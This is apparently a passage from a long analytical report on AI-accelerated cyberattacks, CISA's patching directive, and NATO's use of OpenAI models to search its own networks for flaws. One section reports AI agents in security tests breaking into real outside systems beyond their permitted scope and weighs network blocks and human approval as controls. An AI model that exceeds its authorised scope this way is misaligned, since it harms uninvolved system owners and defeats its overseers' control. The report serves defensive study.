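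The published accounts of Ellermann-Kingombe's remark include no measurements. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a patching directive for U.S. civilian agencies, is similarly cautious. It warns that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch's release and possible exploitation. Kevin Mandia, Alex Stamos and Morgan Adamski, all prominent in American cybersecurity, made stronger claims in Otto's *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (2026). They said in March that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them and that exploit development was speeding up.

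The average time from disclosure to exploitation is hard to measure because researchers can count only the attacks that someone detects. If a maker discloses a flaw on March 1, attackers first use it on March 3, and a victim notices on April 10, the records will show 40 days instead of two. Garrity writes in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that evidence of exploitation is often available days, months or even years before CISA adds a flaw to its catalog. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells earlier warnings, but the delay is still a problem for anyone who uses the catalog's dates to measure attackers' speed.

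Other biases make attackers look faster than they are. Averages usually leave out flaws that nobody has attacked, although defenders had plenty of time to repair those. They also tend to be too short for recent flaws. An average calculated in December for flaws disclosed that year can't include a June flaw that attackers will first use the following spring. Better detection can also produce a false trend. If victims start noticing attacks after three days instead of 40, the measured interval falls even though attackers haven't sped up.

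A warning time of hours is believable for a flaw in widely used software once a patch is public, especially since Google found a system that turned patches into working exploits by itself. Minutes are plausible when an agent only has to adapt an existing exploit to a new target. The remark exaggerates how much time defenders have lost, because they never normally had years of warning. More realistically, warning time has fallen from weeks to days or hours for a growing share of flaws.

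### The Canadian three-hour figure

Greig reports that Canadian cyber officials have dealt with incidents in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in less than three hours. Privileged access means an administrator's powers, such as creating accounts, reading other people's files and switching off alarms.

The three-hour figure measures how quickly attackers can use methods they already have. It doesn't confirm Ellermann-Kingombe's claim, because it doesn't show how quickly they can turn a new flaw into an exploit. The three hours start when attackers pick a victim, and by then they may have had a working exploit for months. They may not have needed one, since a stolen password can also lead to an administrator's account.

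Suppose attackers choose a ministry as their target at 9 a.m. and control its cloud accounts by noon, using a flaw that has had a patch for a year. The ministry had a year to prevent the break-in by installing the patch, but less than three hours to notice the attack and stop it. If the attackers had used a stolen password instead, the ministry would have needed quick detection and someone on duty with the authority to lock the accounts.

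The figure also describes particular incidents, not an average. Slower attacks may have been much more common, since the fastest ones are the most likely to appear in a warning. Even so, a security team that reads its alerts the next morning would not have caught any of these intrusions in progress.

### What faster patching achieves

An organization can measure its exposure window in exposed machine-days, the number of exposed machines multiplied by the days each is exposed.

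Suppose an organization has 1,000 machines with the same flaw. The maker releases a patch on day 0, and attackers have an exploit one day later. If staff patch every machine on day 14, each is exposed for 13 days, a total of 13,000 machine-days. If they patch every machine on day 2, each is exposed for one day and the total is 1,000. Installing the patch seven times as fast cuts the exposure by 92 percent.

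The result depends heavily on when the exploit appears:

| Exploit exists from | Exposed machine-days, patched on day 14 | Exposed machine-days, patched on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days after the patch | 0 | 0 |
| 1 day after the patch | 13,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 hour after the patch | about 13,960 | about 1,960 |
| 7 days before the patch (zero-day) | 21,000 | 9,000 |

When attackers needed a month to exploit a flaw, an organization that patched in two weeks was as safe from it as one that patched in two days. Once attackers need only a day, the slower organization is exposed for 13 days and the faster one for one day. A further drop to one hour adds 7 percent to the slower organization's exposure but nearly doubles the faster one's. Attacks within the "hours or even minutes" Ellermann-Kingombe mentioned would therefore matter most to organizations that already patch quickly. Most others would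 reduce their exposure far more by shortening their own two-week delay than the faster attacks would increase it.

Real organizations also miss some machines, which might include laptops in a storeroom or a forgotten server. If staff patch 950 machines on day 2 but don't reach the last 50 until day 60, the total rises from 1,000 to 3,900 machine-days, and those 50 machines account for about three-quarters of it.

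Break-ins don't necessarily rise in proportion to machine-days. An attacker who scans the internet every few hours will probably find an exposed server within a day, and one server may be enough. It also matters which machines stay unpatched. If only 100 of the 1,000 machines face the internet, staff can patch those on day 2 and the rest on day 14. The total is still 11,800 machine-days, but only 100 are on machines an outsider can reach directly, compared with 1,300 if staff patch everything on day 14.

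Many organizations repair flaws much more slowly than in either case. Tenable, a company that sells software for finding flaws, cites an annual breach report by the telecommunications company Verizon. The report found that organizations had fully repaired only 26 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalog in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier. A 46 percent rise in the number of flaws needing repair would produce the same decline even if organizations made as many full repairs as the year before. Defenders would then have more flaws to repair, and installing each patch faster would only partly solve that problem.

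### More break-ins than responders can handle

In a Reuters survey of 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms, many investigators reported that breaches had risen by 30 to 100 percent. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) carries the survey in full. Individual answers varied widely, and some firms compared October with the rest of 2026 instead of with a year earlier.

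| Firm | October 2026 |
|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Five times as many calls from regular customers |
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks as a year earlier |
| Cisco | More than twice its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% on a year earlier |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% on a year earlier |
| Rapid7 | Up 41% on a year earlier |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% on a year earlier |
| Sophos, Huntress | Flat on a year earlier |

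These figures can't simply be averaged, because some firms counted incidents and others counted calls. Calls probably overstate the increase, since one break-in could produce several. Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, said that on October 29 the firm turned away as many victims as it had from January to June, and each of them presumably called another firm.

The rise in the survey could come from attackers exploiting new flaws sooner, or from more attackers using old exploits against machines that have gone unpatched for months. Rapid7's experience fits the second explanation fairly well, since lower-level intrusions rose sharply but the number of severe incidents stayed level. Christiaan Beek, a vice president there, was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. Sophos had no more incidents than a year earlier but billed 23 percent more hours, so its average case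 took more work.

The shortage of responders can make each break-in worse. If a victim has to wait three days for an investigator, the intruder has three more days to copy files or move to other machines.

### Why military networks are slow to patch

A military organization has to test a patch against the other software it relies on, which takes time. For example, an update to the ministry's file-upload software might change the format of a date and cause the program that schedules ammunition deliveries to reject every order. Skipping the tests is dangerous. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world.

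Old equipment adds to the delay. Armed forces keep ships and radars in service for decades, often with their original computers. The maker may have stopped issuing patches or gone out of business, and new software may not run on the old machine. Staff then have to isolate the machine or replace it, and replacement can take years. Many classified networks also have no connection to the internet, so staff have to check each update and carry it across by hand. That isolation also makes the networks harder to attack, which gives defenders some extra time to install the update.

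Downtime can also delay repairs, because installing a patch often means restarting a server. An office can do that on a Sunday night, but a headquarters that tracks aircraft needs its systems running at all hours. It can run two copies of the system and patch one at a time if the second copy has been paid for.

These reasons don't justify a two-week wait for every machine. A public website that accepts contractors' bids can go down for an hour without endangering anyone, and it is among the first systems outsiders can attack. A military organization could patch such sites within a day or two and save its long tests for the systems that operations depend on.

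### What CISA's directive requires

CISA issued BOD 26-04, a compulsory order to federal civilian agencies, on June 10, 2026. It tells them to repair the most dangerous flaws quickly and lets them postpone the others. Urgency depends on four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the machine from the internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalog of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers are known to have used?
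- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
- Would the exploit give the attacker partial or total control of the machine?

According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, federal agencies have three days to repair a cataloged flaw on a public machine if attackers can automate the exploit or gain total control. Less urgent flaws have deadlines of 14 or 60 days, and some can wait until the machine's next major upgrade. In the example of 1,000 machines and an exploit that is ready after one day, patching on day 3 would leave 2,000 exposed machine-days, compared with 13,000 for patching on day 14.

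Patching doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, so the directive also requires agencies to check some machines for signs of a break-in. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out the recommended schedule. Within two hours of CISA adding a serious flaw to the catalog, staff should work out whether it calls for such a check. During the first day, they should save evidence from the machine's memory and only then install the patch, because switching the machine off erases the memory. They should have a full report within three days.

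The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also pointed out that the guidance doesn't address flaws that attackers exploit before CISA catalogs them, or flaws that have no patch. The first gap is serious because the schedule for emergency checks starts when CISA lists the flaw, and by then attackers may have been exploiting it for weeks. Agencies also have to answer some of the questions themselves. Garrity reports that CISA had published ratings for only 45.8 percent of flaws.

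When a rating is missing, FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, tells providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't. This is sensible because, although it will make some flaws look more urgent than they are, the opposite mistake could leave a server open to thousands of automated attacks.

Kevin Greene of BeyondTrust told SecurityWeek that the directive concentrates too much on individual flaws. He argued that agencies can't patch everything and should also limit what each account can do, a step that CISA itself recommended in November. BeyondTrust sells tools for controlling access, so it would profit from that advice.

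The new deadlines apply from December 7, 2026, after the breaches at Agriculture and the FBI became public. An earlier directive already set deadlines for cataloged flaws, but agencies faced no penalty for missing them, according to SecurityWeek. The new directive doesn't cover national security systems or certain systems run by the military and intelligence agencies. It doesn't apply to NATO's networks either, though NCIA could adopt the same four questions.

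### Are the flaws old or new?

Sean Cairncross, then the U.S. national cyber director, argued in September that AI "hasn't created a new set of problems" but had exposed ones that were decades old. He blamed a long failure to fund and prioritize basic security (Starks, 2026, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). On this view, governments mainly need to do routine work they have put off, such as installing patches and removing forgotten servers.

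The events of October partly support Cairncross, because AI only revealed flaws that already existed. Researchers used it to find long-hidden flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and European governments took sites offline on October 21, according to Claims Journal. But better upkeep wouldn't have protected those governments, because nobody can install a patch for a flaw that nobody has found. The flaws did no harm until AI made them findable, and then governments had to shut down services in a hurry.

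Cairncross is therefore right about where most of the flaws come from, but defenders can't judge how urgent a flaw is from its age. He also said that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure". If AI keeps uncovering old flaws faster than makers and users can repair them, that time will help only the governments that use it to clear their backlog of unrepaired flaws.

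## How NATO uses AI to find weaknesses in its own networks

AI has made it much easier for defenders to look for flaws before attackers find them. NATO is using AI "to hunt for weaknesses in its own systems", according to DiMolfetta and Konkel, but the alliance has published very little about how the search works and nothing about what it has found.

| Question | What is public | What NATO hasn't published |
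|---|---|---|
| Who searches? | NCIA gives NATO's "core institutions" access to the models | Which institutions run searches, and how many people check the results |
| With which models? | OpenAI's cybersecurity models | The versions, and whether other companies' models do the same work |
| Which systems? | NATO's "own systems" | Whether they include classified networks, and whether AI reads code or tests live machines |
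| How much? | Up to 300 billion tokens a month | How much of that goes to searching for flaws |
| With what results? | Nothing | The number of flaws found, confirmed and repaired |

The token figure is a poor measure of the size of the search. EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't specify what period the figure covers. NATO gets the models through Daybreak, OpenAI's program for vetted defenders, who also use it to investigate suspicious activity. Some of the tokens may therefore not have been used to find flaws.

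Raw token counts also rise quickly, because an AI agent typically sends the model the whole record of its work again at every step. If an agent needs 100 steps to investigate one suspected flaw and sends an average of 50,000 tokens each time, the investigation uses 5 million tokens. At that rate, 300 billion tokens a month would cover 60,000 investigations. A tenth of NATO's tokens would still cover 6,000, which is enough for a serious search, though most investigations might find nothing.

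The successes in OpenAI's announcement came from other organizations. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, used the models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions run. CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, used them to help find six in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. Zorz reports that the makers have issued fixes for all ten. In the same coverage, NCIA's head, Dylan Browne, said the agency would learn more about "token consumption, usage patterns and the underlying economics" as it used AI more, which suggests that NATO is still working out how much of this work to buy.

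NATO has good reason to keep some details secret. If it announced 200 flaws in one command's logistics system, attackers would know where to look. A yearly total that named no systems would reveal much less, and Britain has already published a similar figure. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how British departments tested the most advanced models on government systems.

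Some of the flaws NATO finds may eventually appear in the public CVE catalog. NCIA (2026) announced on August 5 that its NATO Cyber Security Centre could now assign CVE identifiers, the numbers the software industry uses to track publicly disclosed flaws. CyberScoop reported that AISLE, a company that finds flaws with AI, gained the same status at the same time. The new role would be useful if NATO's staff found a flaw in a commercial product, but it doesn't show that they have found any, with or without AI. The catalog covers only flaws in products, so it would not list a badly configured NATO server.

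### How a search works

CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, provides the best public guide to how NATO might run such a search. It built its own system from publicly available models. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* describes a group of agents that divide up a penetration test, each looking for one kind of flaw and sharing what it learns with the others.

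Suppose a NATO headquarters runs the same file-upload software as the imaginary defense ministry. A search could go like this:

1. Staff list every machine and program, who is responsible for it and what it connects to. AI can help by comparing purchase records with scans of the network, which may turn up a server everyone had forgotten.
2. A model reads the code and the settings. In the upload software, it follows a file's name from the web page to the point where the server uses it, and notices that nothing checks the name along the way.
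3. An agent tries to confirm the flaw by exploiting it in an isolated copy of the server. If that fails, the report may be wrong, or the agent may have made a poor attempt, so an analyst takes a look.
4. Staff rank the confirmed flaws by danger. A flaw on a public server that leads to secret plans comes before one on a printer in a locked room.
5. Someone repairs the flaw. CERT-EU's system drafts a patch and can submit it to the program's developers for review. If NATO bought the software, it has to report the flaw to the maker and protect the server in some other way until a patch arrives.
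6. An agent attacks the repaired copy, using the original exploit and variations on it. Staff also check that ordinary uploads still work, because AI-written patches sometimes introduce new problems.

Defenders have some advantages over attackers in finding flaws. NATO knows which machines it owns, can read their settings and can practice on copies, while an outsider has to work all this out through the public web page. Once a flaw is found, though, the attacker has the easier job. CERT-EU emphasizes that an attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to check every report and repair every real flaw correctly.

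### Reading code and testing a live network

NATO could be searching its "own systems" by having models read source code or by having agents attack working machines, and these methods find different problems.

A model that reads code can examine a function used only once a year, and it can't crash anything by reading. But the code doesn't show whether an administrator chose a weak password or connected a test server to the internet by mistake. An agent on the live network can find both problems, but it can also overload an old server, lock people out of their accounts by guessing passwords, or delete a file that someone needs.

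Artex's agents have often got in through weak passwords and missing login checks, which shows why reading code isn't enough. A NATO server whose administrator password was "admin" would be vulnerable even if its upload software had no flaws. NATO also buys much of its software from companies that don't share the source code. A model then has to analyze the program in the form that the machine runs, which is harder. CERT-EU notes that OpenAI has released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that can do this.

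An isolated copy is a good compromise if it has the same software and settings as the real server. An agent can attack it during working hours, and staff can restart it if it crashes. But copies usually have made-up data and fewer connections to other machines, and they go out of date when an administrator changes the real server but not the copy. NATO would still need some tests on live machines, preferably short ones at quiet times and limited to what the copy can't show.

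### How well AI finds flaws

In August 2025, DARPA, the U.S. military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and wrote working patches for 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the code. CERT-EU puts the average cost at about $152 per task, which presumably covers computing but not the people who built the systems.

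Planted flaws make a fair test because the organizers know which ones the systems missed. They may also be easier to find than flaws that have survived years of expert review. Experts have examined the code of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, for decades, but AISLE's system found all 12 of the flaws that OpenSSL's makers disclosed together in January 2026.

Models have also become much better at proving that a flaw is real. Anthropic tested two of its models on known flaws in part of the Firefox browser. According to CERT-EU, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Defenders can run an exploit in an isolated copy to confirm a flaw, which can save hours of argument about whether a report is correct, but attackers benefit from the same skill.

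The share of reported flaws that turn out to be real varies widely. In the first half of 2025, an automated testing company called XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports to organizations that accept them from outsiders, which confirmed and resolved 130, or 12 percent. Some of the others may have been real flaws that the organizations hadn't dealt with yet. In November 2026, ENISA and CERT-EU reported on a search of 27 software projects with several advanced AI models. The projects' maintainers confirmed about 84 of the 88 issues they assessed, or 95 percent.

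The gap between 12 and 95 percent exaggerates how much the models improved. Reviewers at the two EU bodies probably discarded weak reports before sending any out, while XBOW's figure depends partly on how quickly the owners worked. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI gave no separate rate for its own models. The review covered source code, not live applications, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026), which cites The Defiant. The 95 percent is therefore good evidence that a careful team can produce reliable reports from code, but little evidence of how accurate NATO's agents would be on a live network.

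*AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Echo gave the same three open-source projects to Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The models produced 446 findings. Echo removed repeats, false positives, intended behavior and flaws that an attacker couldn't reach, which left 121 distinct potential issues. Only one of these appeared in all three models' results, 20 appeared in two, and 100 appeared in just one.

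So little overlap suggests that the models missed many issues. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both, and the same method gives a rough estimate here. The average model found about 48 issues, and the average pair had about 8 in common, so each model found about a sixth of what another had found. If each also found about a sixth of all the issues, the three projects contained about 300, and the three models together missed more than half of them.

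The estimate is crude. It would be too high if many of the single-model findings were wrong, and too low if some flaws were much harder to find than others. Even so, one model's failure to find flaws is weak evidence that software is safe. NATO has a security reason to use models from more than one company, although each additional model produces more reports to check.

### Why checking and repair set the pace

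Suppose a search of NATO's networks produces 1,000 reports in a day, and 30 percent of them describe real flaws. That share is close to the 27 percent of findings that survived Echo's checks, though some of the findings Echo deleted were repeats. Each analyst works 40 hours a week and needs two hours to check a report. Technicians can make 50 repairs a week, and they start as soon as the analysts confirm the first flaws.

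The analysts have 2,000 hours of checking to do, and the technicians have 300 flaws to repair. How long the whole job takes depends on the number of analysts:

| Analysts | Real flaws confirmed per week | Weeks to check every report | Weeks to repair every real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 25 | about 25 |
| 5 | 30 | 10 | about 10 |
| 10 | 60 | 5 | about 6 |
| 20 | 120 | 2.5 | about 6 |

With eight or fewer analysts, the technicians repair each week's confirmed flaws with time to spare, so the speed of checking limits how many flaws are fixed. With nine or more, the analysts confirm flaws faster than the technicians can repair them, and hiring more analysts makes almost no difference. Producing the 1,000 reports in an hour instead of a day would not help in any of these cases.

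More accurate reports would reduce the time spent checking them. If 95 percent described real flaws, as in the ENISA and CERT-EU review, the analysts would need only 316 reports to find the same 300 flaws. Five analysts could check those in a little over three weeks instead of ten weeks. The repairs would still take six weeks.

Checking the reports may also cost more than the search. At an assumed $75 an hour, two hours of checking cost $150 per report, about the same as one of DARPA's tasks. If 30 percent of reports are real, that comes to $500 for each real flaw, before repairs. CERT-EU estimates that each new generation of models has cut the cost of the same analysis roughly tenfold. Analysts' pay isn't falling, but AI that proves more flaws by itself could considerably reduce the time they spend on each report.

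If NATO repeated the search every month and each search produced 1,000 new reports, NATO would confirm 3,600 real flaws a year, provided it had at least 12 analysts. The technicians could repair 2,600 of them, which would leave 1,000 known flaws unrepaired at the end of the year.

A similar backlog appeared in Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to let selected organizations search important software for flaws with Mythos. The model produced 23,019 candidate findings, according to eWeek's *EU AI Cybersecurity Plan Brings Model Evaluation Into Enterprise Risk Planning*. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* gave an early count of more than 1,500 confirmed critical flaws, of which almost 100, or less than 7 percent, had patches. The share was bound to start low because software makers need time to write and test patches. But Anthropic expected as many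 as 3,900 confirmed flaws, so the makers had far more work ahead.

The British government did better. Muncaster reported that it had patched hundreds of the flaws its departments found. A department can correct a bad setting on its own server the same afternoon, but an outsider who finds a flaw in someone else's product has to wait for the maker to fix it. NATO can fix its own settings and any software it wrote, but it depends on suppliers for the rest.

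Volunteers who maintain open-source software have felt the pressure most. In January 2026, the developers of cURL, a program that transfers data for many other products, ended their bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting flaws. In April, HackerOne stopped accepting submissions to a larger bounty program because AI-generated reports, some good and some worthless, had overwhelmed the people who had to check them and fix the flaws. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) calls AI an enormous opportunity for open-source projects and also "a mounting operational challenge". NATO's networks almost certainly contain some of this software, so NATO relies partly on people it doesn't employ to fix flaws in its networks.

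OpenAI acknowledges this limit of its own product: "Vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone" (quoted in Constellation Research, *OpenAI expands Daybreak program, updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, lands partners*). Many organizations are slow to act on such reports. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 45 percent of the IT service providers in an ENISA survey took more than three months to patch critical systems. More technicians would only partly solve this, because organizations that ENISA (2026) consulted expected more frequent patches to cause more disruptions.

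NATO should keep searching even before it has caught up on repairs, because a search also lets it choose which flaws to repair first. Suppose 30 of the 300 real flaws could give an outsider control of an important system. If five analysts check the reports in random order, some of those 30 will wait nearly ten weeks. If a model first sorts the reports by likely danger and puts all 30 among the top 100, the analysts can confirm them in the first week and the technicians can repair them by the end of the second. The other 270 flaws, which matter much less, would still take about as long as before.

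### Wrong reports and stolen lists

Models sometimes report a flaw that doesn't exist, or rate a trivial one as critical. The usual safeguard is to require a working exploit before a person reviews the report. This removes most false positives, but also real flaws that the agent couldn't exploit. A better rule would be to send proven flaws straight to the technicians and have a second model or an analyst review the unproven ones, starting with those on machines that outsiders can reach.

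A wrong rating can do more harm than an invented flaw. An analyst might waste two hours on an invented flaw, but if a model rates the missing check in the upload software as minor, the report could sit near the bottom of the list for months while the server stays open. Staff can catch some of these mistakes by examining a random sample of the low-rated reports every week.

A successful search also produces a list of flaws that spies would want to steal. A list of 1,000 unrepaired flaws in NATO's networks, with instructions for exploiting each one, would save an attacker months of work. This kind of theft has happened to F5, a company that makes equipment for managing network traffic. F5 disclosed in October 2025 that state-backed hackers had stolen some of its source code and information about flaws it hadn't yet repaired.

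NATO could keep such a list on a separate system, let each team see only the flaws it has to repair, and delete the exploits once the repairs are done. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, an intruder there might be able to read NATO's code and the model's findings without entering a NATO network.

Strict secrecy slows repairs, because technicians work faster when they can search the whole list and see that several reports have the same cause. The best protection is to keep the list short by repairing the weaknesses on it. Temporary protections for a server that is waiting for a patch also make its entry less useful to a thief.

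The risk that someone steals the list of flaws is no reason to avoid searching for them. The flaws exist whether or not NATO lists them, and attackers now have AI agents that can look for them. The list adds to the danger only if someone steals it before NATO has dealt with the worst flaws.

### Agents that leave their permitted scope

A penetration test has a scope, the set of machines that the testers may attack. Human testers who leave it by accident usually notice that a company name or address looks wrong, and stop, but AI agents don't always stop.

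Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

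These cases involved Claude models, while the models NATO is known to use come from OpenAI. But the configuration error was a human mistake that could happen with any company's model. The cases don't show how often agents leave their scope, because they don't include the number of tests that went as planned.

NATO's networks exchange messages and files with those of its members, so an AI agent testing a NATO server might find a saved password for a computer in a member's defense ministry. If the agent's goal is to get as far as possible, it might use that password. It would then be breaking into an ally's system without permission, and the ministry's defenders might take it for a real attack.

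Anthropic's cases show that telling an agent to stay within its scope isn't enough. The network should block every address that isn't on the approved list, and before each test someone should confirm the block by trying to reach an outside machine. Agents should also work from accounts that expire when the test ends and can't open anything outside it. If an agent still gets out, a complete log lets NATO quickly tell the affected ally which machines the agent touched.

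NATO stresses the need to keep people in control of AI systems, InternetUA reports. At the alliance's November cyber conference, Ellermann-Kingombe spoke of the "secure use of AI-enabled capabilities", according to The Brussels Times. NATO hasn't published rules for how human control should work in a test, such as which steps need approval and who gives it. CERT-EU is more specific, recommending that a person stay involved in decisions about exploiting flaws and disclosing them.

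A person can't approve everything an agent does. At 60,000 investigations a month with 100 steps each, approving every step would take 100,000 hours a month, even at one minute per step. That is full-time work for nearly 600 people. One approval per investigation would take 1,000 hours, or about six people. Each of them would approve hundreds of requests a day and would probably soon stop reading them carefully.

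Human approval makes most sense at the point where a test moves from an isolated copy of the network to the live one. Agents could work freely on isolated copies, but a person would have to approve each test on a live machine, including its target, time limit and allowed actions. Most attempts would fail on the copy, so there should be few enough requests for someone to read each one properly.

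## NATO's agreements with OpenAI and Amazon

NATO searches its networks with OpenAI's models, and its members can now keep classified information marked NATO Restricted in Amazon's data centers. OpenAI announced its work for the alliance on November 17, 2026, two months after Amazon won approval to handle the information. These arrangements give NATO technology it couldn't build itself, but also make it rely on American companies that have to obey orders from the U.S. government.

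### What OpenAI provides

OpenAI's interest in NATO became public in March 2026. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff that the company was looking to put its technology on all of NATO's classified networks. A spokeswoman then told The Wall Street Journal that Altman had misspoken and that the opportunity concerned unclassified networks, according to *OpenAI looking at contract with NATO source says*, a wire story carried by the Philippine broadcaster DZRH. Techzine's *After Pentagon deal OpenAI sets its sights on NATO* noted that the talks might not lead to a contract. It is unclear whether they led to the cybersecurity work that OpenAI announced in November.

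That work had begun before the announcement. Anadolu Ajansı's *OpenAI, siber güvenlik modellerini NATO'nun erişimine sunacak* ("OpenAI will make its cybersecurity models available to NATO") described it in the future tense, but OpenAI's statement included a figure for the tokens NATO had used in a month. OpenAI disclosed the arrangement on November 17, but its starting date isn't public.

NATO gets the models through Daybreak, which OpenAI launched earlier in 2026. CDO Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak* (2026) describes it as a combination of OpenAI's models and its programming agent, Codex. Daybreak can review code, check patches, examine the outside software a program relies on, and work out how someone might attack a system. OpenAI limits access to vetted users doing authorized work.

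NCIA passes this access on to what OpenAI calls NATO's "core institutions", a term that neither side has defined. These don't appear to include the members' own ministries. Zorz reports that France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, and national agencies in Germany and Poland have their own access, as does Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, which uses Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure. A defense ministry in another member country would presumably have to apply to OpenAI directly.

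OpenAI says it keeps to NATO's principle of responsible and secure AI use, Anadolu Ajansı reported. That promise is broad, and the detailed terms remain private, including the price, the length of the arrangement, where OpenAI processes NATO's data, how long it keeps them, and how much notice NATO would get if the company ended the service.

The company has been more open about its work for the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, describes some of that contract's limits, including a ban on deliberate surveillance of "U.S. persons or nationals". A similar clause would not protect a Belgian or Turkish officer whose messages passed through a model, so NATO would need broader wording. OpenAI's *Government national security partnerships* introduces principles for all such work, which the company wrote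 with help from David Kris, an outside national security expert. Principles offer weaker protection than a contract because a company can usually change them without asking its customers.

NATO's main public comment on the arrangement is a statement that OpenAI published from Dylan Browne, the head of NCIA. Browne said experience with the models would help the agency "evaluate competing solutions and make informed procurement decisions." This suggests that NCIA is still comparing suppliers and hasn't committed to OpenAI for the long term.

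Price could affect that choice. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was committing $1 billion to a related program that subsidizes access to its models for water systems, electricity providers and local governments. There is no sign that NATO gets a discount. If it does, its current bills are a poor guide to what it will pay once its staff depend on the service.

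### The AI agent exercise and Cyber Coalition

NATO operators built and deployed AI agents at Crossed Swords 2026, not Cyber Coalition 2026. Both exercises took place in Estonia within five weeks, but Tucker reported on the agents on November 17, ten days before Cyber Coalition began.

| | Crossed Swords 2026 | Cyber Coalition 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | November 2–6 | November 27–December 4 |
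| Organizer | A cyberdefense research center in Tallinn | NATO |
| Participants | More than 250 | About 1,300 or more than 1,800 |
| Training | Attack and defense | Defense |
| Reported use of AI agents | Yes | No |

The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, which runs Crossed Swords, is NATO-accredited but isn't part of NATO's command structure. *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026) reports that more than 250 people from over 40 countries attended the exercise. NATO has 32 members, so some of the "NATO operators" in the headlines came from partner countries.

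OpenAI supported a new part of the training, in which participants used Daybreak to build agents for cyber operations, then ran and evaluated them. According to EconoTimes, participants worked alongside the agents, and instructors emphasized human oversight. The organizers and OpenAI have described what participants did but haven't released any results. Useful results would include how often the agents reached their goals, how often someone had to stop them, and whether teams with agents did better than teams without.

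Crossed Swords also trains people in offensive cyber operations. Kovacs (2026) reported in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* that the organizers had made agents and Daybreak part of this training. At the 2025 exercise, the center's director, Tõnis Saar, called for "a wartime mentality, including strong offensive cyber capabilities", according to Estonian World's *Cyber exercise Crossed Swords starts in Tallinn*.

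That fits awkwardly with Daybreak's image as a program for defenders. The organizers authorized the attacks on the practice network, much as a client authorizes a penetration test, so the exercise did not necessarily break any of OpenAI's rules. But an operator who learns to direct agents against a practice network could use the same skill against a real one. The public doesn't know whether OpenAI's terms would allow a NATO member's military to do that with Daybreak.

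Cyber Coalition is much larger, and countries use it to practice working together. In this year's scenario, an unnamed opponent launched coordinated attacks on Eastern Europe and the Balkans to disable energy systems and disrupt aviation and railways. The opponent's methods resembled those of Russia's intelligence services. In earlier years the teams defended imaginary countries, but this time they practiced responding to attacks on their own countries' digital systems, according to InternetUA's summary of a Financial Times report. Ukrainian specialists also took part.

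Using the teams' real countries tests national plans better than using an invented one, because a team may discover, for example, that its railway operator has nobody on duty at night. The accounts don't describe what the teams found. Vesti, a Russian state broadcaster, reported that the teams practiced detecting malicious activity, judging its effect on operations and restoring what it had damaged.

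The attendance figures conflict. Vesti, citing NATO's press service, reports about 1,300 specialists from 29 allies, plus representatives of partner countries. Laranjeira (2026), in *E se toda a Europa fosse alvo de um ciberataque coordenado?* ("What if all of Europe were the target of a coordinated cyberattack?"), gives more than 1,800 military and civilian participants, also from 29 allies. InternetUA's summary of the Financial Times report gives the same total.

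The higher figure, 1,800, is probably right. NATO Allied Command Transformation reported 1,300 cyber defenders from 29 allies for the 2025 exercise, so the 1,300 given for 2026 may be the previous year's count. Vesti also calls the 2026 exercise the largest in NATO's history, which would be wrong if it had only matched 2025. It is also possible that 1,300 counts only the cyber specialists and 1,800 counts all participants.

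### What Amazon may store for NATO's members

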